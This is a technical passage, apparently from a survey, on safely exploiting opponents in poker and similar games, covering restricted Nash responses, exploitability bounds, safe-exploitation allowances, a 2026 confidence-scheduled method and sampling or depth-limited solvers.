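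The same choices follow from the RNR's objective, which is to maximise p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability. Under this objective, an extra unit of exploitability is worth accepting only if it brings more than (1 − p)/p units of gain. The risky reply in tic-tac-toe brings one unit of gain for one unit of exploitability, so it is worth choosing once (1 − p)/p is below 1, which means p is above 1/2. The jumps at p = 2/3 and p = 8/9 in rock-paper-scissors come from the same comparison.

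The price matches the player's real beliefs only if an opponent who departs from the model does the greatest possible damage. Suppose the player thinks that the model is right with probability q, and that an opponent who departs from it will inflict only a fraction f of the exploitability. The player then wants to maximise q × gain − (1 − q) × f × exploitability, which is what an RNR does at

p = q / (q + (1 − q)·f)

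With q = 1/2 and f = 1/4, this gives p = 0.8, so a player who is only half convinced by the model may have good reason to set p well above 1/2.

The fraction f depends on the strategy, however, so no fixed value converts a player's belief into the right p. In the 2007 matches, the RNRs for PsOpti4 and A80 won 22 and 47 mb/h less than CFR5 against programs other than their targets. These shortfalls were roughly 22% and 47% of the RNRs' own exploitability, which was close to 100 mb/h. The best responses to the same two programs won 225 and 377 mb/h less than CFR5, but these larger shortfalls were less than 5% of the best responses' exploitability, which was over 7,000 and 8,000 mb/h.

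### The gain limits the exploitability

A player can put a ceiling on an RNR's exploitability without computing a best response to it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0 and never gains less than 0, so it scores at least 0 on p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability. The RNR has the highest score of any strategy, so its score is also at least 0. Rearranging gives, for p below 1,

exploitability ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × gain against the model

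In rock-paper-scissors at p = 2/3, the factor p/(1 − p) is 2. The response that plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 gains 1/6, so its exploitability is at most 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, which is also its actual exploitability. At p = 0.8 the response is the same, but the factor is 4 and the bound rises to 2/3. As p rises toward 8/9, the bound approaches 4/3, although nobody can lose more than 1 per round. The bound is exact at p = 2/3 because the response and the equilibrium strategy score equally there. At higher values of p the response scores more than the equilibrium strategy, and the bound becomes loose.

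Milec and colleagues proved a bound of this form in 2021 for a version of RNR that looks only a limited number of moves ahead. Their theorem has extra terms for errors in the solver and in the estimated values of later positions. They note that without those errors the bound also holds for ordinary RNR, and that as far as they know Johanson and colleagues didn't state it. In their Leduc hold'em experiments the bound was very loose. At p = 0.5 it allows the exploitability to equal the gain, but the exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. However, when they used approximate values for later positions, the exploitability could exceed the gain against opponents who played close to equilibrium.

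Stopping the solver early can cause the same kind of error in an ordinary RNR. If the strategy's result in the modified game is δ below the best possible, the ceiling rises by δ/(1 − p), which is 2δ at p = 0.5 and 100δ at p = 0.99.

The bound also gives a safe starting value for p. No response gains more against the model than the best response. If the best response gains B and the player will tolerate an exploitability of ε, any p up to ε/(ε + B) is safe. For the model of A80, B is a little over 1,000 mb/h, so with ε = 100 mb/h the formula gives about 0.09. This is probably far lower than necessary, but finding it takes only one best-response calculation.

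### Searching for a target exploitability

To get closer to the limit, the player has to search over p and measure each response's exploitability, as Johanson and colleagues did in 2007. The search is simple because exploitability never falls as p rises, provided the solutions are exact. To see why, take a lower p with price k and a higher p with price k′, so that k is greater than k′. Let the responses have gains G and G′ and exploitabilities E and E′. Each response is the best choice at its own price:

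- G − kE ≥ G′ − kE′
- G′ − k′E′ ≥ G − k′E

Adding the two lines and cancelling the gains leaves (k − k′)(E′ − E) ≥ 0, so E′ is at least as large as E.

The player can therefore start with the range from 0 to 1, test the middle, and keep the half that contains the target. Seven tests narrow p to within 0.01, which would have taken the Alberta group about a week at most in the five-class hold'em abstraction. A search for a risky response needs finer steps near 1, because small changes in p there greatly change the weight on worst-case losses relative to winnings against the model. That weight falls from 1 to 1/9 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and to 1/99 as p reaches 0.99. If the exploitability jumps past the target, the player can still reach it by randomising between neighbouring responses, as before.

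The player has to repeat the search for p for each opponent, because p sets how heavily risk counts against gain, and the opponent's mistakes determine how much risk is worth taking at that weight. Take a milder rock-paper-scissors model that plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each. Every strategy gains only 40% as much against it as against the model that plays rock half the time, so the first jump away from equilibrium comes at p = 5/6 instead of p = 2/3. At p = 0.8, a player facing the milder model stays at equilibrium, while a player facing the original one accepts an exploitability of 1/3.

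The hold'em curves differ in the same way. Johanson and colleagues computed most of their intermediate points at values of p between 0.75 and 0.90 for PsOpti4 and between 0.40 and 0.60 for A80, presumably because those ranges contained the most useful trade-offs.

A tighter form of the bound shows why the ranges lie so far apart. An equilibrium strategy usually gains something against the model too, and the same argument then limits the RNR's exploitability to p/(1 − p) times its *extra* gain over the equilibrium strategy. Solving for p gives the lowest p that could produce an exploitability of 100 mb/h. The estimates below take the extra gain to be the difference between what the RNR and CFR5 won from the target in the 2007 matches.

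| Target | Extra gain of the RNR over CFR5 (mb/h) | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| A60 | 489 | 0.17 |
| A80 | 252 | 0.28 |
| PsOpti6 | 111 | 0.47 |
| PsOpti4 | 49 | 0.67 |
| S1399 | 44 | 0.69 |
| S1239 | 41 | 0.71 |
| S2298 | 14 | 0.88 |

These figures are rough, because the bound applies to gains against the model in the abstract game, while the winnings come from full hold'em against the real programs. But the figures differ widely between opponents. A setting of 0.5 would be too low to reach the target exploitability against PsOpti4 or any of the S-programs, and might overshoot it against A60.

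### Exploitability in the abstract game and in the real one

The search controls exploitability within the abstraction. For years nobody could check how that related to exploitability in full hold'em, because a best-response calculation had to visit every state of the game. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made the check possible by evaluating together all the hands a player might hold and by splitting the work into 24,570 independent parts. Evaluating one strategy took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

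Exploitability was much higher in the full game than in the abstract games. An equilibrium strategy that the Alberta group had used in a 2008 match against human players was exploitable for 235 mb/h in the full game, and one from a smaller abstraction for 267 mb/h. Among seven programs from the 2010 computer competition, exploitability ranged from 135 to 422 mb/h. CFR typically brings a strategy within a few millibets of equilibrium inside its abstraction, so almost all of this exploitability comes from what the abstraction leaves out. A player who limits exploitability to 100 mb/h in an abstract game shouldn't expect that limit to hold in the full game.

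Adding a fixed allowance for the abstraction wouldn't solve the problem, because exploitability in the abstract game and exploitability in the full game can rank strategies differently. The 2008 version of Orange, computed with the 7% bonus for winning, was exploitable for 227 mb/h in the full game, slightly less than the 235 mb/h of the ordinary equilibrium strategy from an abstraction of the same size. Johanson and colleagues also tracked two strategies as CFR improved them, and found that exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even as exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. A small increase in p could therefore lower exploitability in the full game while raising it in the abstract game, or the reverse.

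A sensible compromise is to search in the abstract game and run the slow calculation only on the few responses the player might use.

It is less clear how low the real figure needs to be. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent who didn't know the whole strategy in advance could win even 135 mb/h from the least exploitable program. That program lost to the top-ranked one by 3 mb/h (±2), although the top-ranked program was exploitable for 300 mb/h. The limit matters most when the opponent can study the strategy or learn from a long series of hands.

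### Checking the gain on held-out hands

Choosing p to meet an exploitability target doesn't prevent overfitting to the opponent model. The gain against the model rises with p even when the model is mostly noise, so a player who picks p from a curve computed against the model will tend to set it too high.

In rock-paper-scissors, a value of p that suits 200 recorded rounds is far too high for 20, which is one reason to raise p during play as the data grow. Suppose the opponent plays all three moves equally often, so no strategy can gain anything. The player builds a model by counting moves over 20 rounds, then computes an RNR at p = 0.8. If any move appears nine or more times, the response leaves equilibrium and takes on risk with no possible gain. This happens in about 56% of samples. The response leaves equilibrium in only about 2% of samples with 200 rounds at the same p, and in about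 4% with 20 rounds at p = 0.6.

The usual remedy in statistics is to build the model from some of the recorded hands and hold back the rest. The player then computes responses at several values of p and estimates what each would have won in the held-back hands. Playing the responses against a second model built from the held-back hands would be a poor test. Both models would assume that the opponent calls in situations that neither set of hands covers, so a response that exploits those imaginary calls would still do well.

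Reweighting the hands themselves is safer. Suppose the recorded player was Probe, which calls or raises with probability 1/2 each, and the response would have made the recorded choice with probability 0.8. The hand's weight is then multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each of the player's later decisions multiplies it by the corresponding ratio. Probe never folds, but the calculation can include folds because a player who folds loses the chips they have already put in. The weights depend only on the player's own choices, so this check also works when the opponent's cards stay hidden.

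The estimates are noisy, however. At a standard deviation of 6,000 millibets per hand (mb/h), 100,000 held-back hands give a standard error of 19 mb/h, and uneven weights make it larger. The best response to Orange wins only 28 mb/h, so with this many hands we could reject a response that loses 100 mb/h but could hardly choose between p = 0.7 and p = 0.8. Comparing the responses on the same hands cancels some of the luck.

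If the held-out gain clearly peaks at some p, the player has no reason to go higher, even if exploitability is still below the limit, because a higher p adds risk and reduces the real winnings. With fewer than 100,000 hands of Orange, RNR's gain peaked at p = 0. Held-out hands from the same source can't show how a response would do against an opponent who changes strategy, so the player still needs the limit on exploitability. Johanson and colleagues ran a harder test in 2007 by holding back whole programs, BluffBot and Monash, but they used them to evaluate finished teams, not to choose p.

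### What Pmax adds in a data biased response

In a DBR, the observation counts already reduce the confidence where data are scarce, so the cap, Pmax, matters mainly where data are plentiful. With the 1-Curve and a single observation, lowering Pmax from 1 to 0.9 raises the opponent's freedom only from 50% to 55%. With 999 observations, the same change raises it from 0.1% to about 10%.

Capping confidence at Pmax lets the player allow for errors that don't show up in the counts, such as a biased sample or a change in the opponent's play, even at information sets with thousands of observations. The theorem that justifies the s-Curve doesn't include this cap, so it doesn't help set Pmax.

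The player also cannot interpret Pmax as setting how much exploitability to accept for each unit gained against the model. In the earlier invented game, where the opponent goes left or right twice, a confidence of 0.9 at each decision makes option A the DBR. Option A gains 1 against the model and has an exploitability of 10, whereas the bound for RNR would limit the exploitability to 9.

Raising the confidence can make a DBR safer. At 0.95 in the same game, A earns about 0.88 against the restricted opponent and B earns about 1.32, so the DBR switches to B and its exploitability falls from 10 to 5. A binary search over Pmax could therefore discard the half of the range that contains the better response. A player who sets Pmax by a target exploitability, as Bard and colleagues did, should compute responses across a grid of values and measure the exploitability of each.

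## Can confidence be raised during play without losing the safety limit?

A player with no recorded hands from an opponent should start with p at 0. A higher p becomes easier to justify as hands accumulate, unless the opponent is playing badly on purpose. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe an opponent who starts very conservatively and turns aggressive once the other player has probably begun to exploit that style. An opponent can also do this without planning it from the start, by noticing that a run of bad cards has made them look timid and taking advantage of that impression.

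In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can fake a weakness without losing anything on average. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time for 100 rounds while the player gathers data with the equilibrium strategy, which averages 0 against any opponent. When the player switches to paper, the opponent switches to scissors and wins every round until the player notices.

Ganzfried and Sun still find the worst-case opponent in an RNR "excessively conservative" for a player who is fairly sure of the model. They prefer to guard against strategies close to the model, and they show that small errors do little harm. If no payoff is larger than M, the opponent has N moves, and the model is within δ of the true probability of each move, the player's expected result changes by less than M × N × δ. In rock-paper-scissors, errors below two percentage points change it by less than 0.06 per round. But an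 opponent who switches from 25% scissors to 100% is far from the model, so a player who may be facing a deceiver needs a limit that holds against every strategy.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows how to exploit opponents while keeping the expected total at or above the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). In their method, the player risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm call an opponent's strategy a *gift* if it does worse than a best response against at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies. Folding the king to a bet in Kuhn poker is a mistake of this kind, because the king is the highest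 card.

The player keeps a running allowance k, which starts at 0, and repeats three steps in each round:

1. Choose a strategy whose exploitability is at most k.
2. After the round, find the worst expected result that this strategy could have had against any opponent strategy that fits the cards and actions seen.
3. Add that result to k and subtract the value of the game.

In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses one point to each of the other three, the value is still 0. If the opponent forfeits once, the allowance k rises to 1, and the player can risk playing paper in the next round. If the opponent answers with scissors, k falls back to 0 and the player returns to equilibrium, having lost only the point gained from the forfeit. The ordinary game has no gifts, because every strategy does equally well against the equilibrium strategy. So k stays at 0, and the player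 may not exploit even an opponent who always plays rock.

The allowance counts expected results, not the points actually won. Suppose a player at equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors wins a round by luck, which happens one time in three, and then risks that point by playing paper. An opponent who has made no mistake can take it back with scissors, so the player loses a third of a point on average.

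Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed several ways to use the allowance k. Risk What You've Won in Expectation plays the ε-safe best response in every round, with ε = k. Another algorithm plays the equilibrium until k covers the exploitability of a full best response. A third waits until k would cover a full best response in every remaining round, so with an allowance of one point it would play paper only in the last round.

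The proof of safety is short:

- The allowance never drops below 0. The strategy's exploitability is at most k, so one round can reduce k by no more than k.
- On average the allowance grows no faster than the player's true expected gain, because step 2 assumes the worst opponent strategy that fits the observations.

The expected total gain is therefore at least the expected final allowance, which is at least 0. The opponent can change strategy at any time without affecting the argument.

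In poker the allowance grows slowly because the player sees only a few of the opponent's decisions in a hand and has to assume that the opponent would have played all the others as damagingly as possible. If the opponent's visible actions include no mistake, the hand reduces the allowance by the full exploitability of the strategy played.

The method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which players of large games rarely have. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of whatever strategy the player starts from. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly defines exploitation as safe if it leaves the player no more exploitable than before.

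Jeary and Turrini tested their version in Kuhn poker with six cards, over matches of 1,000 hands. One opponent acted at random throughout. Another feigned weakness by acting at random for 100 hands, then punished the player with a best response for the other 900. The player started with either a strategy for the full game or one for a three-card version, extended to six cards. The table shows average winnings per hand, with an ante of 1.

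| Starting strategy | Guaranteed minimum | Random opponent, no exploitation | Random opponent, with allowance | Switching opponent, no exploitation | Switching opponent, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Three-card version | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

Exploitation helped even against the opponent who switched, gaining about 6 antes per match for the player who started from the full-game strategy. The player could risk no more than the opponent had lost by playing 100 hands at random. In the same match, the algorithm that delays exploitation the longest did slightly worse than no exploitation, scoring −0.0420 against −0.0412, presumably because it had not yet begun exploiting when the opponent stopped making mistakes.

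The three-card strategy earns more from the random opponent than the better strategy does, but its worst-case result is lower. Any opponent who doesn't inflict that worst case adds to the amount the player can risk, so a player with a poor worst case can risk more.

### A loss allowance for every hand

A running allowance limits the player's total loss, whereas a fixed ε per hand lets the permitted total grow with every hand.

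Some rules fall between these two. McCracken and Bowling's ε rose and fell with results much as k did, but they also added a small amount each round regardless of results, for example β/t in round t for some constant β. These additions total about 7.5β after 1,000 rounds and 9.8β after 10,000. The average loss they permit per round shrinks towards 0 while the total keeps growing, and Jeary and Turrini object that the proof of safety holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

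*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) aims to keep a player's total loss, relative to a chosen safe strategy, below a constant however long the match lasts. The player should also learn to do about as well on average as the best single action. Existing learning algorithms can achieve both in a game written as a payoff matrix if the player sees what every action would have earned. If the player sees only the payoff of the action taken, achieving both is impossible when the safe strategy always takes the same action, so the paper puts a condition on the safe strategy.

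The case for accepting a loss on every hand is that a stricter player may never get to act. In July 2026 Li and Huang published a preprint on a program that does accept one, which they call confidence-scheduled restricted responses, or CS-RNR. It works as follows in Leduc hold'em:

1. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in the 12 groups of similar decisions described earlier.
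2. At hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 of an 800-hand match, it compares 30 action frequencies with those of equilibrium play. It builds an opponent model from the frequencies that clearly differ.
3. It solves the restricted game for this model, with the restriction applied at each decision, as in a DBR. The permitted values of p are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and p can rise by at most two steps at a time.
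4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each candidate in the full game and discards any candidate above the limit. If the response at the current p fails with the updated model, the program lowers p until one passes.
5. It plays the accepted strategy without any change until the next check.

If no frequency clearly differs from equilibrium, the program goes back to the equilibrium strategy.

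### Crediting only confirmed deviations

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable if a player checks it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but a player who checks after every hand and acts as soon as the interval excludes equilibrium play will eventually act on a fluke. Li and Huang therefore use *confidence sequences*, which are wider intervals that have the stated probability of containing the true frequency at every sample size simultaneously. Li and Huang allow a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in the whole match and divide it equally among the 30 frequencies.

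The program counts a deviation as confirmed only if the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation in the interval. Suppose the equilibrium strategy folds 20% of the time in some group of decisions, and the opponent has folded 60% of the time, in 90 of 150 decisions. By Li and Huang's formula, the interval runs from about 41% to 79%. The program therefore assumes that the opponent folds 21 percentage points too often, although the observed excess is 40 points.

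It adds these 21 points to the equilibrium probability at each information set in the group, so where equilibrium play folds 10% of the time, the model folds 31% of the time. Setting every probability in the group to 41% would be simpler, but the model would then fold too rarely at an information set where equilibrium play folds 50% of the time.

These precautions protect the gain. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the intervals contain the true values, and the information sets in a group share the same deviation, the model's only error is to make the opponent look closer to equilibrium than they are. The check in step 4 limits losses.

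### What the exact check guarantees

Let B be the exploitability of the strategy σ that the program has accepted. By the definition of exploitability, and because the program accepts σ only if B is at most ε,

u(σ, τ) ≥ v − B ≥ v − ε for every opponent strategy τ

This covers an opponent who chooses τ after studying σ and everything the program has recorded. The expected total over T hands is at least T × v − T × ε, even if the program changes its strategy along the way. Li and Huang know v only approximately, from a long run of the solver, and any error in that estimate adds to ε.

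The proof doesn't use the opponent model, so errors in the model can't break the limit. An earlier method, from *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011), builds a set of strategies that includes the opponent's own with high probability. The player is safe with the same probability, and that safety depends on what the player has learned about the opponent.

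Li and Huang set ε at 0.15 chips per hand, in a game where each player antes one chip. The guarantee therefore permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands, or 750 over 5,000. Bad luck could make the actual loss larger, since the limit applies only to expected results. A player could rule out any expected loss over the match by replacing ε in the same check with k, Ganzfried and Sandholm's running allowance, but Li and Huang tested only fixed limits.

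### The test in Leduc hold'em

They wrote 24 opponents for the main test. Twelve play the equilibrium strategy except for one or two gross blunders, such as folding the best possible hand to a bet. The other twelve deviate from it slightly throughout, without any gross blunders. Each opponent played ten matches of 800 hands against every method. The table gives the expected gain in the last fifth of the match, after the methods had finished learning.

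| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between best response and equilibrium, p = 0.5 | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR, limit 0.15 | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| DBR, fixed p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 | not checked |

The gate plays the equilibrium strategy until it detects signs of a weakness in the opponent. It then tries a best response in one hand out of ten, and switches to it completely once the winnings from those trials prove that it is profitable. The gate lost to three of the opponents, by up to 0.068 chips per hand, because the trials never produced that proof and kept losing chips.

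CS-RNR earned six times as much as the gate, but only 8% more than the DBR that kept p at 0.5 throughout. Li and Huang report a significance test for its lead over the gate, but not for its lead over the fixed DBR. The small difference makes sense because both methods use the same cautious model, which starts as the equilibrium strategy and moves away from it as deviations are confirmed. The response therefore becomes more exploitative as data accumulates even at a fixed p, and the schedule only adds a second adjustment.

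A further comparison on six of the opponents points the same way:

| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| DBR, fixed p = 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| DBR, fixed p = 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR, limit 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| CS-RNR, limit 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.254 |
| DBR, fixed p = 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |

For about the same exploitability, the schedule and the fixed p earn about the same. CS-RNR lets the player set the exploitability limit in advance, whereas a player with a fixed p finds out the exploitability afterwards. Li and Huang also chose the best fixed p on one set of twelve opponents and tested it on the other, then swapped the sets. The best p was 0.5 each time, and the exploitability stayed below 0.15, though nothing guaranteed that it would.

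The guarantee comes from the exact check, which would work just as well without a schedule. A player could compute the response at p = 0.5, check it, and stay at equilibrium if the response failed. Based on these figures, this simpler program would have earned nearly as much as CS-RNR.

All the cautious methods won less than half of the available money. CS-RNR won 18% of what a best response to the true opponent would have won, although this is a harsh comparison because a best response requires perfect knowledge and has an exploitability of 6.11. Nearly all the gains came from opponents with gross blunders. The fixed DBR averaged 0.370 against these opponents and 0.017 against those with small deviations, of whom it exploited only two. Li and Huang had presented small, scattered deviations as the harder problem their method was meant to address, but 800 hands were too few to make much progress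 on it.

They repeated the study in Liar's Dice, a bidding game in which the players reveal their dice at the end of every round. CS-RNR gained 0.181 per round and the gate gained 0.031. A separate group of twelve Liar's Dice opponents came from stopping an equilibrium solver early, so nobody had designed their mistakes. Against these, CS-RNR gained 0.0065 on average and the fixed DBR gained 0.0055, so the lead was again small.

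### Opponents who adapt

Li and Huang also ran CS-RNR against three opponents who change their play, in five matches of 800 hands each. One of these opponents computed an exact best response every time CS-RNR changed its strategy. CS-RNR's worst hand had an expected loss of 0.0633 chips, the same as the exploitability it had calculated beforehand. With the limit switched off, it lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand to this opponent.

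Another opponent showed a large weakness until p had risen, then punished the response. CS-RNR lost about 7 chips per match to it (0.009 per hand), compared with 1,000 (1.25 per hand) without the safety limit. The remaining opponent played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before starting to make large mistakes. Those early hands diluted the evidence of the mistakes, and CS-RNR stayed at equilibrium to the end.

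The expected loss stayed within the calculated exploitability, allowing for a small solver error, in all 12,000 of these hands and in 24,000 more from Liar's Dice and a larger version of Leduc. This is some evidence that the code works, but it adds little to the proof, because no opponent can do better than a best response. The highest exploitability in the Leduc matches was 0.069, so the adaptive opponents never faced a strategy near the limit of 0.15.

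CS-RNR has no rule for detecting a deceptive opponent. It keeps every count from the start of the match, so if an opponent feigns weakness for 400 hands and then punishes the program for 400 more, half the record still comes from the feigned play. The program may keep trying to exploit a weakness that has disappeared, and the limit caps only its loss on each hand, not the total. Ganzfried and Sandholm's allowance would run out and force the player back to equilibrium.

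### The cost of confirming a deviation

Confidence intervals that hold at every moment are wide. Li and Huang's formula gives a margin of error of about 23 percentage points after 100 observations and 7 after 1,000. The margin of an ordinary 95% interval is at most about 10 points after 100 observations. In 800 hands, each group of decisions gets only 40 to 155 observations. Even with 155, the program uses the observed frequency only if it is at least about 28 points from equilibrium.

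It takes roughly 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time when it should take it 10% of the time, even though that is a substantial mistake. Li and Huang therefore ran longer matches against the twelve opponents with small deviations, using a formula that gives narrower intervals in large samples and halving the ten-point margin. The program confirmed enough to leave equilibrium against 1 opponent within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. Even after confirmation, two of the seven cost the program about 0.002 chips per hand, possibly because a deviation that holds for a group of decisions may not hold at each information set in the group.

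In the larger version of Leduc, which has 780 information sets and five ranks of cards instead of three, the corresponding numbers were 0, 1 and 4 out of 12. Li and Huang also gave three opponents in that game a gross blunder worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a best response. CS-RNR won nothing from them in 800 hands, because the situation where they blundered came up too rarely to confirm the mistake and the program doesn't explore to gather evidence.

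Hidden cards make confirmation even harder. When the opponent's card stays unseen, Li and Huang's program divides the action among the cards the opponent could have held. Guo (2026) explains in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* how this can go wrong. Two opponents can fold equally often, one with weak hands and the other with strong ones. They call for different responses, but a player who rarely sees their cards can't tell them apart, and playing more hands under the same conditions doesn't help.

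Guo's remedy is to check and call to the end of selected hands, which reveals the opponent's cards unless the opponent folds. The player knows how often each holding is dealt and can work out the folds by subtraction. If the opponent should have held a certain weak hand 100 times when facing a bet, and 40 of those hands went to a showdown, the opponent folded the other 60. Playing this way gives up some winnings, so Guo requires each of these information-gathering strategies to respect the safety limit too.

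The number of hands needed then depends on how often a strategy within the limit can reach the decision, a rate Guo calls the *safe observation capacity*. If such a strategy can reach the decision in 5% of hands, and the opponent continues half the time, one hand in 40 is informative. Estimating a frequency to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 100 informative hands, or about 4,000 hands in all. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of hands.

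Allowing a larger loss per hand raises the capacity, with diminishing returns. A player who accepts no loss cannot reach some decisions, so that player could never learn how the opponent acts there. Against an opponent who folds too often on the river, Guo's method raised the gain it could certify from 0.485 to 0.692 with a million hands, far more than in any match in Li and Huang's tests.

The exact check in CS-RNR has a different limitation, which is that it becomes too slow in large games. In Leduc the check takes three thousandths of a second, while solving for the response takes almost seven seconds. In limit hold'em the check is far too slow to repeat several times during a match. A faster approximation would not necessarily be safe, because an approximate best response may miss the most damaging reply and so underestimate the exploitability. The program could then accept a strategy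 that is over the limit. Li and Huang name approximations that are guaranteed not to underestimate exploitability as a main direction for further work.

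## How are these responses computed in games too large to solve whole?

The Alberta group's solver has to work through a large part of the game in every iteration, and it starts again whenever the opponent model changes. Later researchers reduced this computation by sampling single hands and solving only the part of the game just ahead.

### Sampling one hand at a time

In *MCRNR* (2010), Ponsen, Lanctot and de Jong combined RNR with a version of CFR that plays out one hand per iteration and updates only the information sets along the way. Their Monte Carlo RNR works as follows:

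1. The solver makes one seat the restricted opponent and deals the cards at random.
2. At each of the opponent's decisions, it uses the model with probability p and otherwise the strategy it has learned so far. The player always uses the strategy learned so far.
3. At every decision, it ignores these strategies 60% of the time and picks an action uniformly at random, so that it keeps trying all of them.
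4. At the end of the hand, it goes back through the decisions and updates the running total for each action. Hands that it was unlikely to sample count for more.
5. After many hands, the player's average strategy approaches an RNR.

The weights in step 4 make up for the branches that the solver skipped. In the journal version, Ponsen and colleagues work through the first iteration of the plain equilibrium solver in Kuhn poker, where every action starts with probability 1/2. The first player holds the king and bets, and the second holds the queen and folds, losing 1. The probability of sampling this hand is 1/6 for the cards times 1/2 for each of the two actions, or 1/24. The probability of reaching the queen's decision includes only the cards and the bet, so it is 1/12. Dividing 1/12 by 1/24 gives a weight of 2, so folding gets an estimated value of −2. Calling gets 0 because the solver didn't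 try it.

The current strategy folds half the time, so its estimated value is −1. Calling looks better than the current strategy and folding looks worse, so in the next iteration the second player always calls with the queen, even though a call would have lost 2 to the king. Single estimates are often this misleading, but they are correct on average, and each iteration is very quick.

Ponsen and colleagues compared the sampling solver with the original one in several small games, including Goofspiel (a card-bidding game), Liar's Dice and one-card poker with a 500-card deck. With p at 0.5, sampling produced a better approximation in less time, especially early on. They used exact opponent models, so these tests measured the solver's speed, not the effect of model errors. In every game except Liar's Dice, the balance between gain and exploitability changed sharply as p went from 0.97 to 1.

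Step 2 flips a new coin at each decision, so the response is a DBR with constant confidence rather than a true RNR. The journal version describes a single coin flip for the whole hand, but its hold'em program still restricts the opponent at each decision. Ponsen and colleagues found very little difference between the two restrictions in the small games. However, Theorem 1 doesn't cover the hold'em strategies. Those strategies also don't retain their card classes from earlier rounds, so the solver is no longer guaranteed to converge.

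The limit hold'em experiments used about 20,000 observed hands of two programs, Poki and Sparbot, with p set to 0.75. Sparbot plays close to equilibrium, while Poki follows hand-written rules and is much weaker with only two players. The table gives winnings in mb/h over 10,000 hands, with a standard deviation of about 60.

| Opponent | Card classes per round | Equilibrium strategy | Monte Carlo RNR |
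|---|---|---|---|
| Poki | 10 | 59 | 369 |
| Poki | 100 | 191 | 482 |
| Sparbot | 10 | −91 | −39 |
| Sparbot | 100 | 46 | 61 |

The gains against Poki are large, and the differences against Sparbot are within the margin of error. The solver ran for 200 million iterations to find the 10-class responses and 5.4 billion to find the equilibrium strategy. Its responses already exploited Poki after about 20 million iterations, and the solver could run about 6 million in the background during 1,000 hands of play.

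An RNR built from so few hands did harm against Orange. Ponsen and colleagues, however, used a decision tree, a standard learning method that groups similar situations, instead of counting actions separately at each information set. Its five features included the opponent's bets so far and card class. Poki also makes far larger mistakes than Orange, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the better model rather than the weaker opponent. They measured winnings in hold'em but not exploitability, so the results don't show how much risk these responses carry.

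They also suggest that sampling lets a program learn its model during ordinary play, without a special opponent like Probe, because the solver gives more weight to rarely visited situations. But this weighting only corrects the solver's own estimates and adds no information about how the opponent acts in situations that never came up, so the model still has to fill those gaps.

### Searching a few moves ahead

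Sampling saves time but little memory, since the solver must still store running totals for every information set. In no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, programs can avoid storing a complete detailed strategy by calculating most of it during play. At each decision, the program solves a small game, or *subgame*, that starts from the current situation and ends a few moves later at the *depth limit*. At that limit, a *value function*, usually a neural network, estimates what each possible hand is worth if both players continue with equilibrium strategies.

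Solving a subgame separately is harder in games with hidden information than in chess, because the best strategy in the subgame can depend on how the players would act in parts of the game they never reach. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Their techniques for handling it were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at heads-up no-limit hold'em.

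Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses first, in secret, and searches only one move ahead. Every move is worth 0 at equilibrium, so if the search uses those fixed values, always playing rock looks as good as mixing moves. The value function therefore also needs as input the probability that each player made each earlier choice. It can then return −1 for a player who always plays rock, because the opponent will answer with paper.

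In their 2021 paper, Milec and colleagues added an opponent model to this kind of search, in two versions:

- *Continual depth-limited best response* (CDBR) assumes that the opponent always follows the model up to the depth limit.
- *Continual depth-limited restricted Nash response* (CDRNR) uses RNR's modified game instead.

Both use an ordinary equilibrium value function beyond the depth limit. Researchers need to train it only once per game, so the program can respond to a new or updated opponent model within seconds or minutes instead of solving the whole game again.

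### Why the usual constructions misjudge the risk

A program that starts a subgame in the middle of a hand can't assume that the free opponent reaches it with the hands the earlier calculation predicted. If the player's new strategy is weak against certain hands, the opponent could have played earlier rounds to reach the subgame with those hands more often. Programs guard against this with a *gadget*, a set of extra opponent moves at the start of the subgame that represent those earlier choices.

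Two gadgets are common. In the resolving gadget, the opponent decides for each hand whether to enter the subgame or take what that hand would have earned against the player's previous strategy. In the max-margin gadget, the opponent chooses which hand to enter the subgame with.

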